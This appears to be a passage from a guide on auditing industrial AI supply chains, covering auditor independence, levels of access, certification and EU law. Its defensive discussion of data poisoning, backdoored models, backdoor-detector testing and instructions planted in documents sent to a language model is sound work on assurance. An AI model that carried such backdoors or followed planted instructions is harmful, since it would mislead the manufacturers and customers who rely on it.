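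There is still dispute over whether auditors should issue attestations before reliable tests exist. Gekker and colleagues warn that without tests of real security, compliance can become a box-checking exercise. A vendor could keep a thorough register of poisoning risks without ever examining its data. They also want continuous checks in addition to periodic audits, and cite the US nuclear regulator, which stations at least two full-time inspectors at every operating reactor. The argument for issuing attestations now is that most known attacks on AI suppliers used stolen keys and careless release procedures, which ordinary audits can already examine, and waiting for a poisoning test would leave those weaknesses unaudited too.

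It seems better to go ahead with the attestation, provided that the auditor is strict about what it covers. Two requirements of ISAE 3000 make this difficult. The criteria must be complete, so they can't omit anything likely to affect the readers' decisions, and a pump manufacturer would certainly care about a backdoor in the camera. But the auditor must also expect to find the necessary evidence, and there is none for the absence of a backdoor. The solution is to choose a narrower subject and describe it plainly. The table gives some statements that the invented firm might ask an auditor to confirm.

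| Statement | Could the auditor get the evidence? |
|---|---|
| "A second person approved every label change this year." | Yes, from the change log, if nobody could edit it |
| "The live camera model matched the approved file every working day." | Yes, if the firm recorded the hash daily |
| "The model caught at least 285 of the 300 cracked test housings." | Yes, by repeating the test |
| "No supplier sent false delivery dates." | Only for dates that another record can confirm |
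| "The model contains no backdoor." | No |

The firm can still commission a search for backdoors. The auditor should report the result separately from the conclusion about the controls, and state the test's method and known error rates so that customers can weigh it. The auditor can report that the scanner raised no alarm, but not that the model is secure, because no scanner can show that.

An accountant will need a machine-learning specialist for such a test. The Financial Reporting Council permits auditors to use outside experts, but the auditor must evaluate the expert's competence and objectivity, understand enough of the field, and judge whether the work is adequate. The hypothetical firm's integrator probably knows the camera model better than anyone, but it could not serve as the expert because it trained the model.

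## Auditor independence and access

An integrator that audits its own model has an obvious conflict of interest. An outside auditor also has one if the audited firm chooses and pays it. Suppose a pump-housing maker pays an auditor €40,000 a year to examine its inspection camera, and its customers rely on the report. An auditor who finds serious faults may lose next year's fee to a more lenient competitor. The firm's freedom to choose its auditor therefore creates pressure to overlook faults, even without a bribe.

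Selling other services to the same client adds to the pressure on an auditor. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) reports that the energy company Enron, before it collapsed, paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for consulting. An auditor who had also designed the hypothetical firm's data checks would be judging their own work.

### The Gujarat experiment

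The best evidence on this conflict comes from pollution control. Since 1996, heavily polluting plants in the Indian state of Gujarat have had to hire a private auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. Audit teams must be recertified every two years, and an audit firm can't examine the same plant for more than three years in a row and can lose its licence for false reports. But plants paid an average of only about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) per audit, usually less than proper measurements would have cost.

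Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested a different arrangement with the regulator's help. They took 473 plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly chose about half of them for four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a fixed 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and leave a small profit.
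- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on how well an auditor's readings matched the repeat measurements. The most accurate half of the auditors got 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

The colleges also repeated readings at some of the other plants to measure the accuracy of the old system. For particulates (soot and dust), auditors there had reported 93% of plants as within the legal limit, but the repeat readings showed 59% above it. Auditors had reported 73% of the plants at between 75% and 100% of the limit, but only 19% of the repeat readings fell in that range. Across all pollutants, auditors falsely reported about 29% of readings as compliant.

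The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported compliance 18 percentage points less often under the new one, so better auditors alone can't explain the drop. Some false reporting continued, and particulate readings still clustered suspiciously below the limit.

The plants also polluted less, averaging 0.21 standard deviations below the other plants about six months after the last audits. The share of readings within the limit rose by only 2.7 percentage points, which could be chance. Nearly all the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in fewer than 10% where it was less than 1.5 times the limit. Accurate audits of the invented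 firm's camera might change little if its customers never acted on a bad report.

Duflo and colleagues introduced the four changes together, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus helped, but this comparison wasn't randomised.

### Who reports more violations

Many brands hire auditors to check working conditions at their suppliers. Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016), in *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, analysed 16,795 such audits, which one large auditing company conducted at 5,819 factories in 66 countries between 2004 and 2009. The average audit reported 6.5 violations, such as child labour or blocked emergency exits. The researchers compared audits of the same factory, so lasting differences between factories don't explain the results.

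| Circumstance | Reported violations |
|---|---|
| The supplier or its agent paid, instead of the buyer | 8% fewer |
| Somebody on the team had audited the factory before | 4% fewer |
| All-female team, compared with all-male | 6% more |
| Mixed team, compared with all-male | 7% more |
| The best-trained member had taken one more auditing course | 0.14 more per audit |
| The longest-serving member had more experience | More, but with diminishing gains |
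| Somebody on the team had a graduate degree | No clear difference |
| The visit was unannounced | No clear difference |

These results are weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment. Nobody measured the true number of violations, so a team that reported more may have been more accurate or just stricter. The auditing company also didn't assign teams at random, although it told the researchers it chose them based on language, availability and the need for a qualified leader.

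The 8% effect of who paid is much smaller than the 80% fall in false reports in Gujarat. The two figures measure different things, but the gap may also exist because Gujarat plants could choose their own auditors. In the factory data, the buyer nearly always decided which suppliers to audit and who would pay, so a supplier that paid had little chance to shop for a lenient auditor. If this explanation is right, the invented firm's customers should care more about who selects the auditor than about who pays.

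### What should hold for machine learning

The conflict of interest is probably at least as strong in machine-learning audits, because a dishonest result is harder to expose. In Gujarat, anyone with the right instruments could contradict an invented reading. But if an auditor skips the search for backdoors and reports finding none, the report will probably look the same as an honest one.

Repeat checks should still work for anything that a second person can measure. Another auditor can relabel the same photographs, run the same cracked housings past the camera, or recompute a file's hash. If the original auditor invented five results and a second auditor rechecks a random 20% of all the results, the chance of rechecking at least one invented result is $1 - 0.8^5$, or about 67%. With ten invented results, it is about 89%.

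Repeating a backdoor scan is less useful, since both scans may miss the same backdoor. The customers could instead test the auditor by giving it clean models mixed with a few that have known backdoors, as the TrojAI testers did with detectors. They could then base an accuracy bonus on the results. The bonus should also reward correct answers about clean models, because a bonus for each alarm would give the auditor a reason to accuse innocent suppliers.

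The finding about training probably applies here too. A customer should ask which courses in testing models the auditors have taken, rather than rely on an impressive degree. The finding about gender may matter for only some parts of an audit. In interviews, auditors told Short and colleagues that female factory workers talked more openly to women. This could affect interviews with the labelling contractor's staff, but it has no obvious bearing on a hash comparison.

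Rotation is more difficult because returning auditors reported fewer violations, but a new auditor needs time to understand an unfamiliar model. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where learning about a client is expensive. The invented firm's customers could keep the same audit company for three years but change the lead auditor. Rotation alone isn't enough, since Gujarat's three-year limit didn't prevent widespread false reporting.

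A group of pump manufacturers could copy the central fund by setting up their own, paying into it together and choosing the auditor themselves. They should also be suspicious of a very low bid. If the agreed tests would take 15 working days and an auditor charges for five, the auditor is probably planning to leave tests out.

### What each kind of access reveals

An honest auditor can still miss a problem if the supplier gives them too little access. The table shows what the auditor could learn about the invented firm's camera from each kind of access.

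| The auditor receives | What this can reveal | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries only | Error rates on chosen housings; whether a suspected trigger works | How the model reaches its answers; failures on inputs nobody tried |
| Model weights and internal values | Differences from the published base model; weaknesses that random queries would miss | Which records taught the model a mistake |
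| Training data | Wrong labels, suspicious images and who supplied them | Changes that somebody made directly to the finished model |
| Internal records, such as code, logs and test results | Skipped approvals; problems that the supplier already knew about | Anything that nobody recorded or that somebody falsified |

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) calls access to training data and internal records "outside-the-box" access. It treats this as separate from white-box access because an auditor can have all the weights without having any training records.

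Terms such as "white-box access" are risky in customers' contracts because researchers define them differently. Casper and colleagues' definition of white-box access includes permission to fine-tune the model but not access to its source code. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) includes the source code and training procedure, though typically not the training data. Brundage and colleagues put custom fine-tuning in the outside-the-box category. A contract that promises only "white-box access" could therefore lead to a dispute, so it is safer to list the files, records and permissions by name.

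### The case for deep access

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* argues that the ability to query the model should be the minimum for any audit. Queries provide concrete evidence about the specific system and work on any type of model. The paper also says the results are guaranteed to match how the system behaves in practice. This seems too optimistic for hosted models, because Brundage and colleagues report that providers sometimes switch to a weaker model when their servers are overloaded, or update a model in the middle of an evaluation, without telling the evaluators.

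Casper and colleagues accept that queries are useful but think they are not enough for a rigorous audit. A finite number of queries can show that a failure exists, but can't rule one out without further assumptions. With the weights, the auditor can compute how each pixel affects the output and use this to search for failures much more efficiently than by trying photographs at random. A supplier that knows the test inputs could also correct the model's outputs for them without fixing the underlying fault.

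Deeper access also lets the auditor examine parts of the system separately. Suppose the language model that reads the invented firm's offers follows none of the planted instructions in a test. The model itself might be resistant, or a filter in front of it might be removing the instructions. If the filter is responsible, the protection could disappear if the vendor changes or removes the filter. An auditor who can only submit offers and read summaries can't tell which explanation is right.

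When an auditor checks a model for poisoning, the training data and internal records matter at least as much as the weights. They can show who provided a suspicious batch of data and whether the supplier's staff had already noticed it. The auditor can also use the supplier's test results to avoid repeating tests unnecessarily.

Casper and colleagues acknowledge that methods for interpreting a model's internal values are imperfect, and some backdoors are provably undetectable even with all the parameters and training data. It still seems right to ask for deep access for the camera, though it is hardly necessary for the demand forecast.

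### Suppliers' objections and possible answers

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* observes that the more access auditors get, the closer they come to being able to rebuild the system. Suppliers object to giving access for this reason. A camera vendor that spent years collecting photographs of defects doesn't want a competitor to obtain them through an auditor. Some suppliers also deny that auditors need to look inside the system. Casper and colleagues cite Google's claim, made while lobbying the EU in 2021, that methods such as testing inputs and outputs would always verify performance better than access to source code. They call this claim unsubstantiated.

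The auditor can work in a secure review room at the supplier's premises, on a computer that the supplier controls, and leave with notes but no files. Nuclear inspection is a precedent, as the International Atomic Energy Agency sends more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to examine facilities on site. Companies considering a merger use a similar arrangement called a clean team, whose members can see confidential information but take no part in decisions where it could create a conflict.

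The supplier provides the computer for the audit and could load a different model from the one it sells. The auditor should therefore compute the model's hash in the testing room and compare it with the hash of the file on the factory's camera. The supplier also shouldn't be able to watch the tests, because it could then prepare the next version to pass them.

**Remote tests.** A supplier can also let the auditor run approved programs on the model without copying its weights. In one proposal, the auditor writes tests using a mock model and mock data, then sends them to the supplier to run on the real ones. The tests need care because some results could let an auditor reconstruct the weights. Brundage and colleagues mention trials with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute that used secure enclaves, which are protected areas of a processor, to keep both the model and the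 tests confidential. So far the trials have involved only small systems that weren't in commercial use.

The customer doesn't have to see confidential records if a third party it trusts has read them. An auditor can read the full records, summarise them for the customer and state that the summary is fair. METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, did something similar when it read an unredacted safety document and reported publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable. Confidentiality agreements and professional penalties can discourage leaks. Casper and colleagues add that a developer's employees may pose a greater risk of leaks than auditors, because competitors regularly try to recruit them.

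Privacy law, like trade secrecy, restricts access to some datasets. Photographs of pump housings contain little personal data, but labelling records and access logs contain plenty. The labelling contractor could replace each labeller's name with a code and keep the key. If the labels from one code were unusually bad, the auditor could ask for that person's other work without learning who they were. Anyone investigating bribery would eventually need the name, so the contract should specify who can release it.

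Sharing audit reports is the main answer to complaints about cost, and car makers already share assessments of their suppliers. Suppose an audit of a hosted model costs $400,000. A small manufacturer could not afford that alone, but 200 customers could split the cost at $2,000 each. Each customer would still need to test the model on its own documents.

**Contractual audit rights.** Access arrangements don't help if the supplier can refuse them, so the contract should state what the auditor may examine, how soon the supplier must provide it, how the auditor must store it, and who settles disputes. It should also let the customer choose the auditor, because otherwise the supplier could choose a lenient one. Brundage and colleagues recommend that auditors draw adverse conclusions when a company refuses access without a good reason, as financial auditors do. An auditor could report an unjustified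 refusal as a finding, so that a supplier wouldn't look better for withholding a training log than for providing one that reveals problems.

### A proposal for auditing leading AI companies

In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues proposed four levels of assurance for audits of companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI. The levels differ in how much access auditors get, how long the audit lasts, and what kind of deception it could detect. The proposal's costs are loose estimates, and its dates are forecasts.

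| Level | Typical access | Duration and cost | What it can miss | Expected to be feasible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Queries to several model versions, a few internal documents | Weeks to a few months; $300,000 to $600,000 | Any deliberate concealment | Already in January 2026 |
| 2, moderate | Some internal values, part of the training data, staff interviews | Months; $1 million or more | Problems outside the sample, sophisticated fraud | Early to mid-2026 |
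| 3, high | All models and training data, any process | Several years; several million dollars a year | Extremely sophisticated deception | Possibly early 2027 |
| 4, very high | Full access, unannounced inspections, checks of the hardware | Continuous; several million dollars a year | Entirely new methods of evasion | Possibly late 2027 |

The two later dates depend on significant investment starting soon. The paper recommends level 1 as a minimum for all such companies and level 2 as the next goal for the most advanced ones.

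The levels are useful to a customer because they show what an "independent audit" leaves out. At level 1, the auditor mostly takes the company's word about how it trained the model. The auditor gets part of the training data at level 2 and all of it only at level 3. A level 1 report may be good evidence about what the model can do, but it is very weak evidence that nobody poisoned the training data. The paper acknowledges that some other professions wouldn't call a level 1 engagement an audit.

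Independence requirements also increase with each level. At level 1, auditors disclose conflicts of interest in the usual way. Level 2 adds waiting periods for people moving between auditing and the audited companies, and limits how much an auditor can depend on one client's fees. At level 3, someone other than the audited company must pay for the audit. The paper lists insurers, business customers, industry levies and regulator-run funds as possible sources of money, but doesn't recommend one because there is little evidence about how well they work. Gujarat's central fund provides some of the best evidence available.

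Several of the proposal's authors work for organisations that assess or insure AI systems and could gain from a larger audit market. Stephen Casper co-wrote both the proposal and the 2024 paper on access, so their agreement about deep access isn't independent confirmation. The proposal's main weakness for a factory is that it covers only companies at most about a year behind the most capable AI, which would exclude the invented firm's camera vendor, integrator and labelling contractor.

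### What a small manufacturer can obtain

The hypothetical firm pays €20,000 a year for a hosted model, which gives it almost no bargaining power with the vendor. The vendor won't open a review room for a contract that small, and the firm is unlikely to get access to the weights or the training data. In January 2026, even specialist evaluators rarely, if ever, received training data from leading AI companies, and many had only the same kind of query access as a paying customer.

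The firm can realistically get four things:

- It can test the model with its own offers as often as it likes, within the vendor's usage limits.
- It can ask for existing audit reports. Many AI developers may have sound ordinary security, which established audits cover, but outside checks of AI-specific risks are much less developed.
- It can read published evaluations of the model. These mostly concern dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and deception, and say little about whether the model ranks suppliers fairly.
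- It can ask for a fixed model version, notice of changes and a way to export its logs. A vendor may already offer these to all customers, which makes them much easier to get than a special audit right.

When the firm receives a report, it should check who chose and paid the auditor, which model version the auditor examined, what access they had, and what they left out. If the vendor provides only a one-page summary, the firm can ask whether the auditor confirmed that the summary is fair.

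The firm can get its auditor more access by choosing a different product. If it ran a downloadable model on its own computers, the auditor could inspect the weights and confirm every day that the file hadn't changed. The training data would probably still be unavailable, and the firm would have to secure and maintain the computers itself. A smaller vendor that needs the business may also agree to audit rights that a large one would refuse. The firm should ask for these rights before signing the contract, while it can still choose another vendor.

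## Certificates and legal duties

A vendor that refuses to admit a small customer's auditor will often send a certificate instead. The customer then needs to know whether the certificate covers the vendor's organisation, one of its products, or compliance with a law. Each kind has different implications for poisoning, and none guarantees that anyone has searched the training data for it.

### What each document covers

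| Document | What the examiner looks at | Who examines | What it implies about poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Management-system certificate | How an organisation assigns responsibilities, assesses risks and reviews its work | An outside certifier | The organisation has a process in which poisoning ought to come up |
| Product certificate | One product, usually in one version | An outside testing body | Only what the scheme's tests cover, and only for that version |
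| Legal conformity assessment | Whether a product meets the requirements of a law | The provider or an approved outside body, depending on the law | If the law covers poisoning, the provider declares that it has taken suitable measures |

In the EU, a conformity assessment ends with the provider's own declaration and usually a CE mark. For many products the manufacturer does the whole assessment itself, though buyers often assume that an outsider has examined a product with this mark.

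Suppose a labeller at a pump-housing maker's contractor takes bribes to mark cracked housings as "sound". The integrator that trains the camera model on those labels could still hold a management-system certificate, a product certificate and a valid declaration of conformity, all obtained honestly.

### ISO/IEC 42001 and the rules for its certifiers

ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, is the international standard for managing AI within an organisation. An annex lists controls, including some for data quality and provenance. The organisation chooses which controls it needs and justifies leaving out the others. The British Standards Institution's *EN 18286 and EU AI Act webinar* (2026) stresses that the data controls are selectable. An integrator could therefore be certified without adopting the provenance control, if the certifier accepted its reasons for omitting it.

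A customer should ask for the certificate's scope and the list of chosen controls, called the statement of applicability. If the scope covers the integrator's consulting department but not the team that trains models, the certificate is almost irrelevant to the camera. A certificate with the right scope still distinguishes a vendor from many others. *BSI sets AI quality standard for EU high-risk systems* (Lagonsin, 2026) reports that only 24% of business leaders in the British body's research had an AI governance programme.

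ISO/IEC 42006, from 2025, sets requirements for the certifiers, including what their auditors must know about AI. It adds to the general rules for certifiers of management systems, which forbid certifiers from selling clients consulting on the systems they certify. The client still chooses and pays the certifier, so part of the usual conflict of interest remains. Europe has not finished adopting the standard. Germany's standards institute, DIN (2026), published the draft European version in July and took comments until 24 September.

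### The TÜV programme

The German TÜV organisations announced their first joint AI certification programme in November 2026, but regular operation starts in 2027. The programme examines an AI system in its actual use, which makes it closer to a product certificate than to ISO/IEC 42001. It has three modules, AI Core Check, AI Risk Coverage and AI Assurance, which customers can choose separately. The amount of evidence required depends on the use and its risks.

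The pilot partners were a software company, the police of Baden-Württemberg and CoPilot Pflege, which works in care. None is a manufacturer, so the pilot provides little evidence about how the programme would handle a camera on a machining line. If a camera vendor presents one of these certificates, the invented firm should ask which modules it covers, whether the testers checked for poisoning, and which model version they tested.

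### What Article 15 of the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act is one of the few laws that mention poisoning. Article 15 requires high-risk AI systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider must take measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks on the training data (data poisoning) or on pre-trained components used in training (model poisoning). The article also covers manipulated inputs, attacks on confidentiality and flaws in the model.

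This duty requires the provider to take measures, but not to prove that a model is clean. That seems reasonable, since nobody could prove it. An auditor can still ask a definite question under each heading. Under "detect", for example, the auditor can ask which screening test the provider used on its training data and what error rates it measured.

It is unclear whether the phrase "unauthorised third parties" includes insiders. A bribed labeller has permission to enter labels, though not to falsify them, so a provider could argue that the article covers only intruders. The specific mention of data poisoning supports a broader reading. A customer can avoid the dispute by naming the provider's own staff and contractors in the contract.

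### Which industrial systems are high-risk

Article 15 applies only to high-risk AI systems. A system can become high-risk in two ways, one of which is through its use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page gives examples such as safety components in critical infrastructure and tools for managing workers. A program that rated the invented firm's operators by how often they overruled the camera would probably be a tool for managing workers, though the camera itself isn't.

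The other way is for the AI system to be a safety component of a product covered by certain EU laws, or to be such a product itself, if the product requires a third-party conformity assessment. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, narrowed the definition of a safety component. An AI system used solely for non-safety aspects of quality control, convenience or performance optimisation no longer qualifies, but a system does qualify if its failure would endanger health and safety.

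Factories will have to apply this distinction system by system:

- A vision system that stops a robot when a person comes too close has a safety function.
- A model that predicts tool wear to save maintenance costs has none, unless a missed warning could injure someone.
- A camera that looks for scratches on paint is doing ordinary quality control.

The invented firm's inspection camera is a harder case. A cracked housing could burst and injure someone at a customer's plant, so checking for cracks is hardly a "non-safety" aspect of quality control. However, the camera stays in the factory and never becomes a component of the pump. It is part of the machining line, where it sorts housings but does not protect the workers there. It is therefore probably not high-risk, though a lawyer should confirm this.

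The camera needs a fuller audit than any of the firm's other systems, but the EU's main rule on poisoning probably doesn't apply to it. Whether a system is legally classed as high-risk is therefore a poor guide to how much auditing it needs. The firm can still be liable for a cracked housing under ordinary product liability law.

The forecasting model is easier to classify because it isn't part of a regulated product and predicting deliveries of castings isn't a listed high-risk use. Connecting it to the ordering software would raise the financial risk but wouldn't change its legal class.

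### How the 2026 amendments treat machinery

Before the amendments, the maker of a machine with an AI safety component would have had to follow both the AI Act and the Machinery Regulation. The European Parliament and Council moved machinery to a different section of the AI Act's annex, so most of the act no longer applies to it directly. The European Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation through delegated acts (detailed rules made under an existing law), which must apply by 2 August 2028.

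EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), a note from a French organisation that deals with occupational risks, explains that manufacturers should not, in principle, need two separate assessments, but that the effect will depend on what the delegated acts contain. These acts must reflect the AI Act's technical requirements, including Article 15, and its rules on quality management, logs, monitoring after sale and serious incidents.

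That list leaves out Article 25, which requires the provider of a high-risk system and the firms that supply its models, tools or services to agree in writing on the information and technical access the provider will get. The amendments made breaches of this duty punishable by fines. Unless the Commission adds something similar for machinery, a machine builder won't be able to rely on that article when negotiating access to a supplier's training records.

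The Machinery Regulation also requires some protection against tampering. Makers must protect safety-critical software and data against accidental or intentional corruption, and the machine must record interventions in its software. These requirements fit a replaced model file or a changed threshold, but they are much less certain to cover a labelling contractor's archive, which isn't part of the machine.

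The regulation also requires an outside body to assess safety components whose behaviour evolves through machine learning. It is less clear how far this requirement covers a model that stays frozen after training, and whether a component counts as high-risk can depend on the answer.

### Dates

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 17 October 2024 | Deadline for EU countries to put the NIS2 Directive into national law |
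| 2 August 2026 | Most of the AI Act, but not the rules for high-risk systems |
| 11 September 2026 | Reporting duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation, replacing the older directive |
| 2 December 2027 | AI Act rules for listed high-risk uses, such as managing workers |
| 11 December 2027 | Most other duties under the Cyber Resilience Act |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act rules for high-risk AI in regulated products; deadline for the matching machinery requirements |

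The dates given for the Cyber Resilience Act are those in the law as adopted in 2024. The Digital Omnibus on AI postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, which would otherwise have started to apply in August 2026. Auditors who need the current wording can use *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the act from the law firm Osborne Clarke with the changes marked.

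A provider that put at least one unit of a high-risk model on the market before the relevant date can also keep selling that type without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. It is unclear when retraining becomes a significant change. For high-risk systems that continue to learn and have passed a conformity assessment, Article 43 exempts changes that the provider planned and documented beforehand. This exemption resembles the FDA's change plans for medical devices.

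### The supporting standards

A harmonised standard is a European standard that the Commission has referenced in the EU's Official Journal. If a provider follows one, the authorities presume that the provider meets the legal requirements the standard covers (a "presumption of conformity"). The standards for high-risk AI are late. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025.

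Only one of the standards, EN 18286, is ready. It specifies a quality management system for organisations that provide AI systems. CEN and CENELEC, the two European standards bodies that developed it, announced it in July in *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026). The Commission's reference to it took effect on 14 October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* (2026).

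EN 18286 is narrower than ISO/IEC 42001 and follows the AI Act more closely. The British standards body's comparison shows that ISO/IEC 42001 has no equivalent of the act's duties to plan conformity assessments, report serious incidents and communicate with authorities. An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate therefore doesn't show that a provider meets Article 17, the act's rule on quality management. Following EN 18286 supports a claim to meet Article 17 but gives no presumption of conformity with Article 15, so it can't show that the provider's defences against poisoning are adequate.

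The standard meant to support Article 15 is still a draft. CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18282* (2026) has separate parts on data poisoning and model poisoning, each with measures to prevent, detect, respond to, resolve and control attacks. It also includes requirements for poisoning-resistance tests, acceptance criteria, and the events in a system's life that should trigger retesting. If it becomes a harmonised standard, auditors will have common criteria for questions that each firm must now answer for itself.

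The draft offers no guarantee against all attacks. Where a technique isn't reasonably attainable, the provider may use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. An auditor will have to judge those justifications, and two auditors could easily disagree. The draft also leaves conventional cybersecurity to other standards, so an auditor needs separate criteria for it.

The draft's definition of data poisoning is unusually broad because it includes tampering with data that a finished model uses or looks up. A doctored offer sent to the invented firm's language model might count as poisoning under the draft, whereas most researchers would call it a manipulated input. A contract that cites the draft should say which meaning it uses.

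The public comment period for prEN 18282 ended on 15 July 2026, according to DIN. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC's Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional procedure that skips the final vote if the comment stage ends positively. The comments then go into the next version, so if prEN 18282 takes this route, criticism of its poisoning tests might not affect the first edition.

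ETSI EN 304 223, a December 2025 standard from Europe's telecommunications standards body, sets baseline security requirements for AI models and systems from design to retirement. According to the standard, developers may discover poisoned data only after training, if at all. They must document where public training data came from, which gives auditors a record to check. The standard isn't harmonised under the AI Act, so following it gives no presumption of conformity, but a customer can already write it into a contract.

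### The Cyber Resilience Act

The Cyber Resilience Act covers hardware and software sold in the EU that can connect to a device or network. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, check the components they buy, handle vulnerabilities during a support period and keep a software bill of materials. They must also report vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. The invented firm's sealed camera would fall under the act, but a metal pump housing would not.

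A cloud service that supports one of the product's functions can also be covered. The European Commission's *First European standard published to support the Cyber Resilience Act* gives the example of stored recordings from a connected camera. The first standard, published on 18 November 2026, contains general principles for many kinds of product, and more than 30 others are in preparation.

A high-risk AI system that meets the Cyber Resilience Act's requirements can also count as meeting the cybersecurity part of Article 15 of the AI Act, but only as far as the manufacturer's declaration of conformity covers that part. An auditor should therefore read the declaration and the risk assessment behind it. If the assessment covers passwords and software updates but not training data, the manufacturer has a weak basis for claiming that it dealt with data poisoning.

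### Supply-chain duties under NIS2

The NIS2 Directive applies to organisations in listed sectors, including makers of machinery, vehicles and electrical equipment. It generally covers those with at least 50 employees, or with turnover and a balance sheet both above €10 million. It might cover the invented firm as a maker of pump parts, but not if the national authority classes the firm as a metalworking business. The firm has to check its country's law, because the directive works through national legislation.

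Covered firms must manage the security of their relationships with direct suppliers and service providers. They have to consider each supplier's particular vulnerabilities, the quality of its products and its security practices, including how it develops software. Management must approve the measures. Firms must send the authorities an early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours and a fuller notification within 72.

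The directive's list of measures doesn't mention training data, but the duty is broad enough to include a labelling contractor and an integrator with remote access. The duty could matter more to the invented firm than the AI Act does, because it doesn't depend on whether a model is high-risk. Its weakness is that it focuses on direct suppliers. If the contractor passes half the labelling to another company, the firm will learn about it only if the contractor has to disclose it.

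### Comparable duties in the United States

The United States has no general equivalent of Article 15 for factory systems, and CISA's guidance on AI in operational technology is voluntary. Binding duties depend on the customer or the product. Defence contractors that handle sensitive information have to meet the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, which the Pentagon began adding to contracts in November 2025. The certification concerns the confidentiality of that information and has little to do with the integrity of training data. The defence authorisation act for 2026 directs the Pentagon to develop a security framework for AI that covers data poisoning. Makers of connected medical devices have had to give the FDA a software bill of materials since 2023.

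### Who has to do what at the invented firm

The invented firm puts its inspection system into service under its own name, which makes it the system's provider under the AI Act, even though an integrator trained the model. The publisher of the downloaded vision model does not become the system's provider. The firm is also the deployer, the organisation that uses the AI system. The table assumes that neither the camera nor the forecast is high-risk and that NIS2 covers the firm.

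| Law | Duties of the invented firm | Duties of its suppliers |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act | Support its staff's understanding of AI | The same for their own staff; more if they provide high-risk systems |
| Machinery Regulation | None as a buyer of finished machines; a manufacturer's duties if it builds a machine for its own use | Machine builders assess the machine and protect its safety software |
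| Cyber Resilience Act | None for plain housings | The camera vendor secures the product, handles vulnerabilities and reports attacks |
| NIS2 | Manage supplier risks for both models and report significant incidents | Only what the contract requires, unless NIS2 covers them too |

The duties would change if, for example, the firm asked the integrator to retrain the camera to stop a press whenever a hand came into view. The camera would then have a safety function, and the firm could take on a manufacturer's duties for the modified machine. A vendor that had sold the camera for quality control might reasonably refuse to supply the evidence for this new use.

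None of these laws makes a foundry responsible to the firm for falsifying delivery dates that the firm uses as training data. Article 25 also exempts suppliers of free and open-source components from the written agreement, unless they supply a general-purpose AI model. The firm therefore has to manage most of its poisoning risk through contracts and its own checks.

The firm could use the measures in prEN 18282 for this, since the draft can also apply to systems that aren't high-risk. The contract with the integrator should name the May 2026 draft and list the chosen measures in full, because the final standard may differ. For the camera, the measures might include screening each new batch of labels, testing every model on housings that the integrator has never seen, and reporting suspected tampering to the firm within a day. For the forecast, the firm could require foundries to keep their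 dispatch records and let its auditor compare them with the carrier's.
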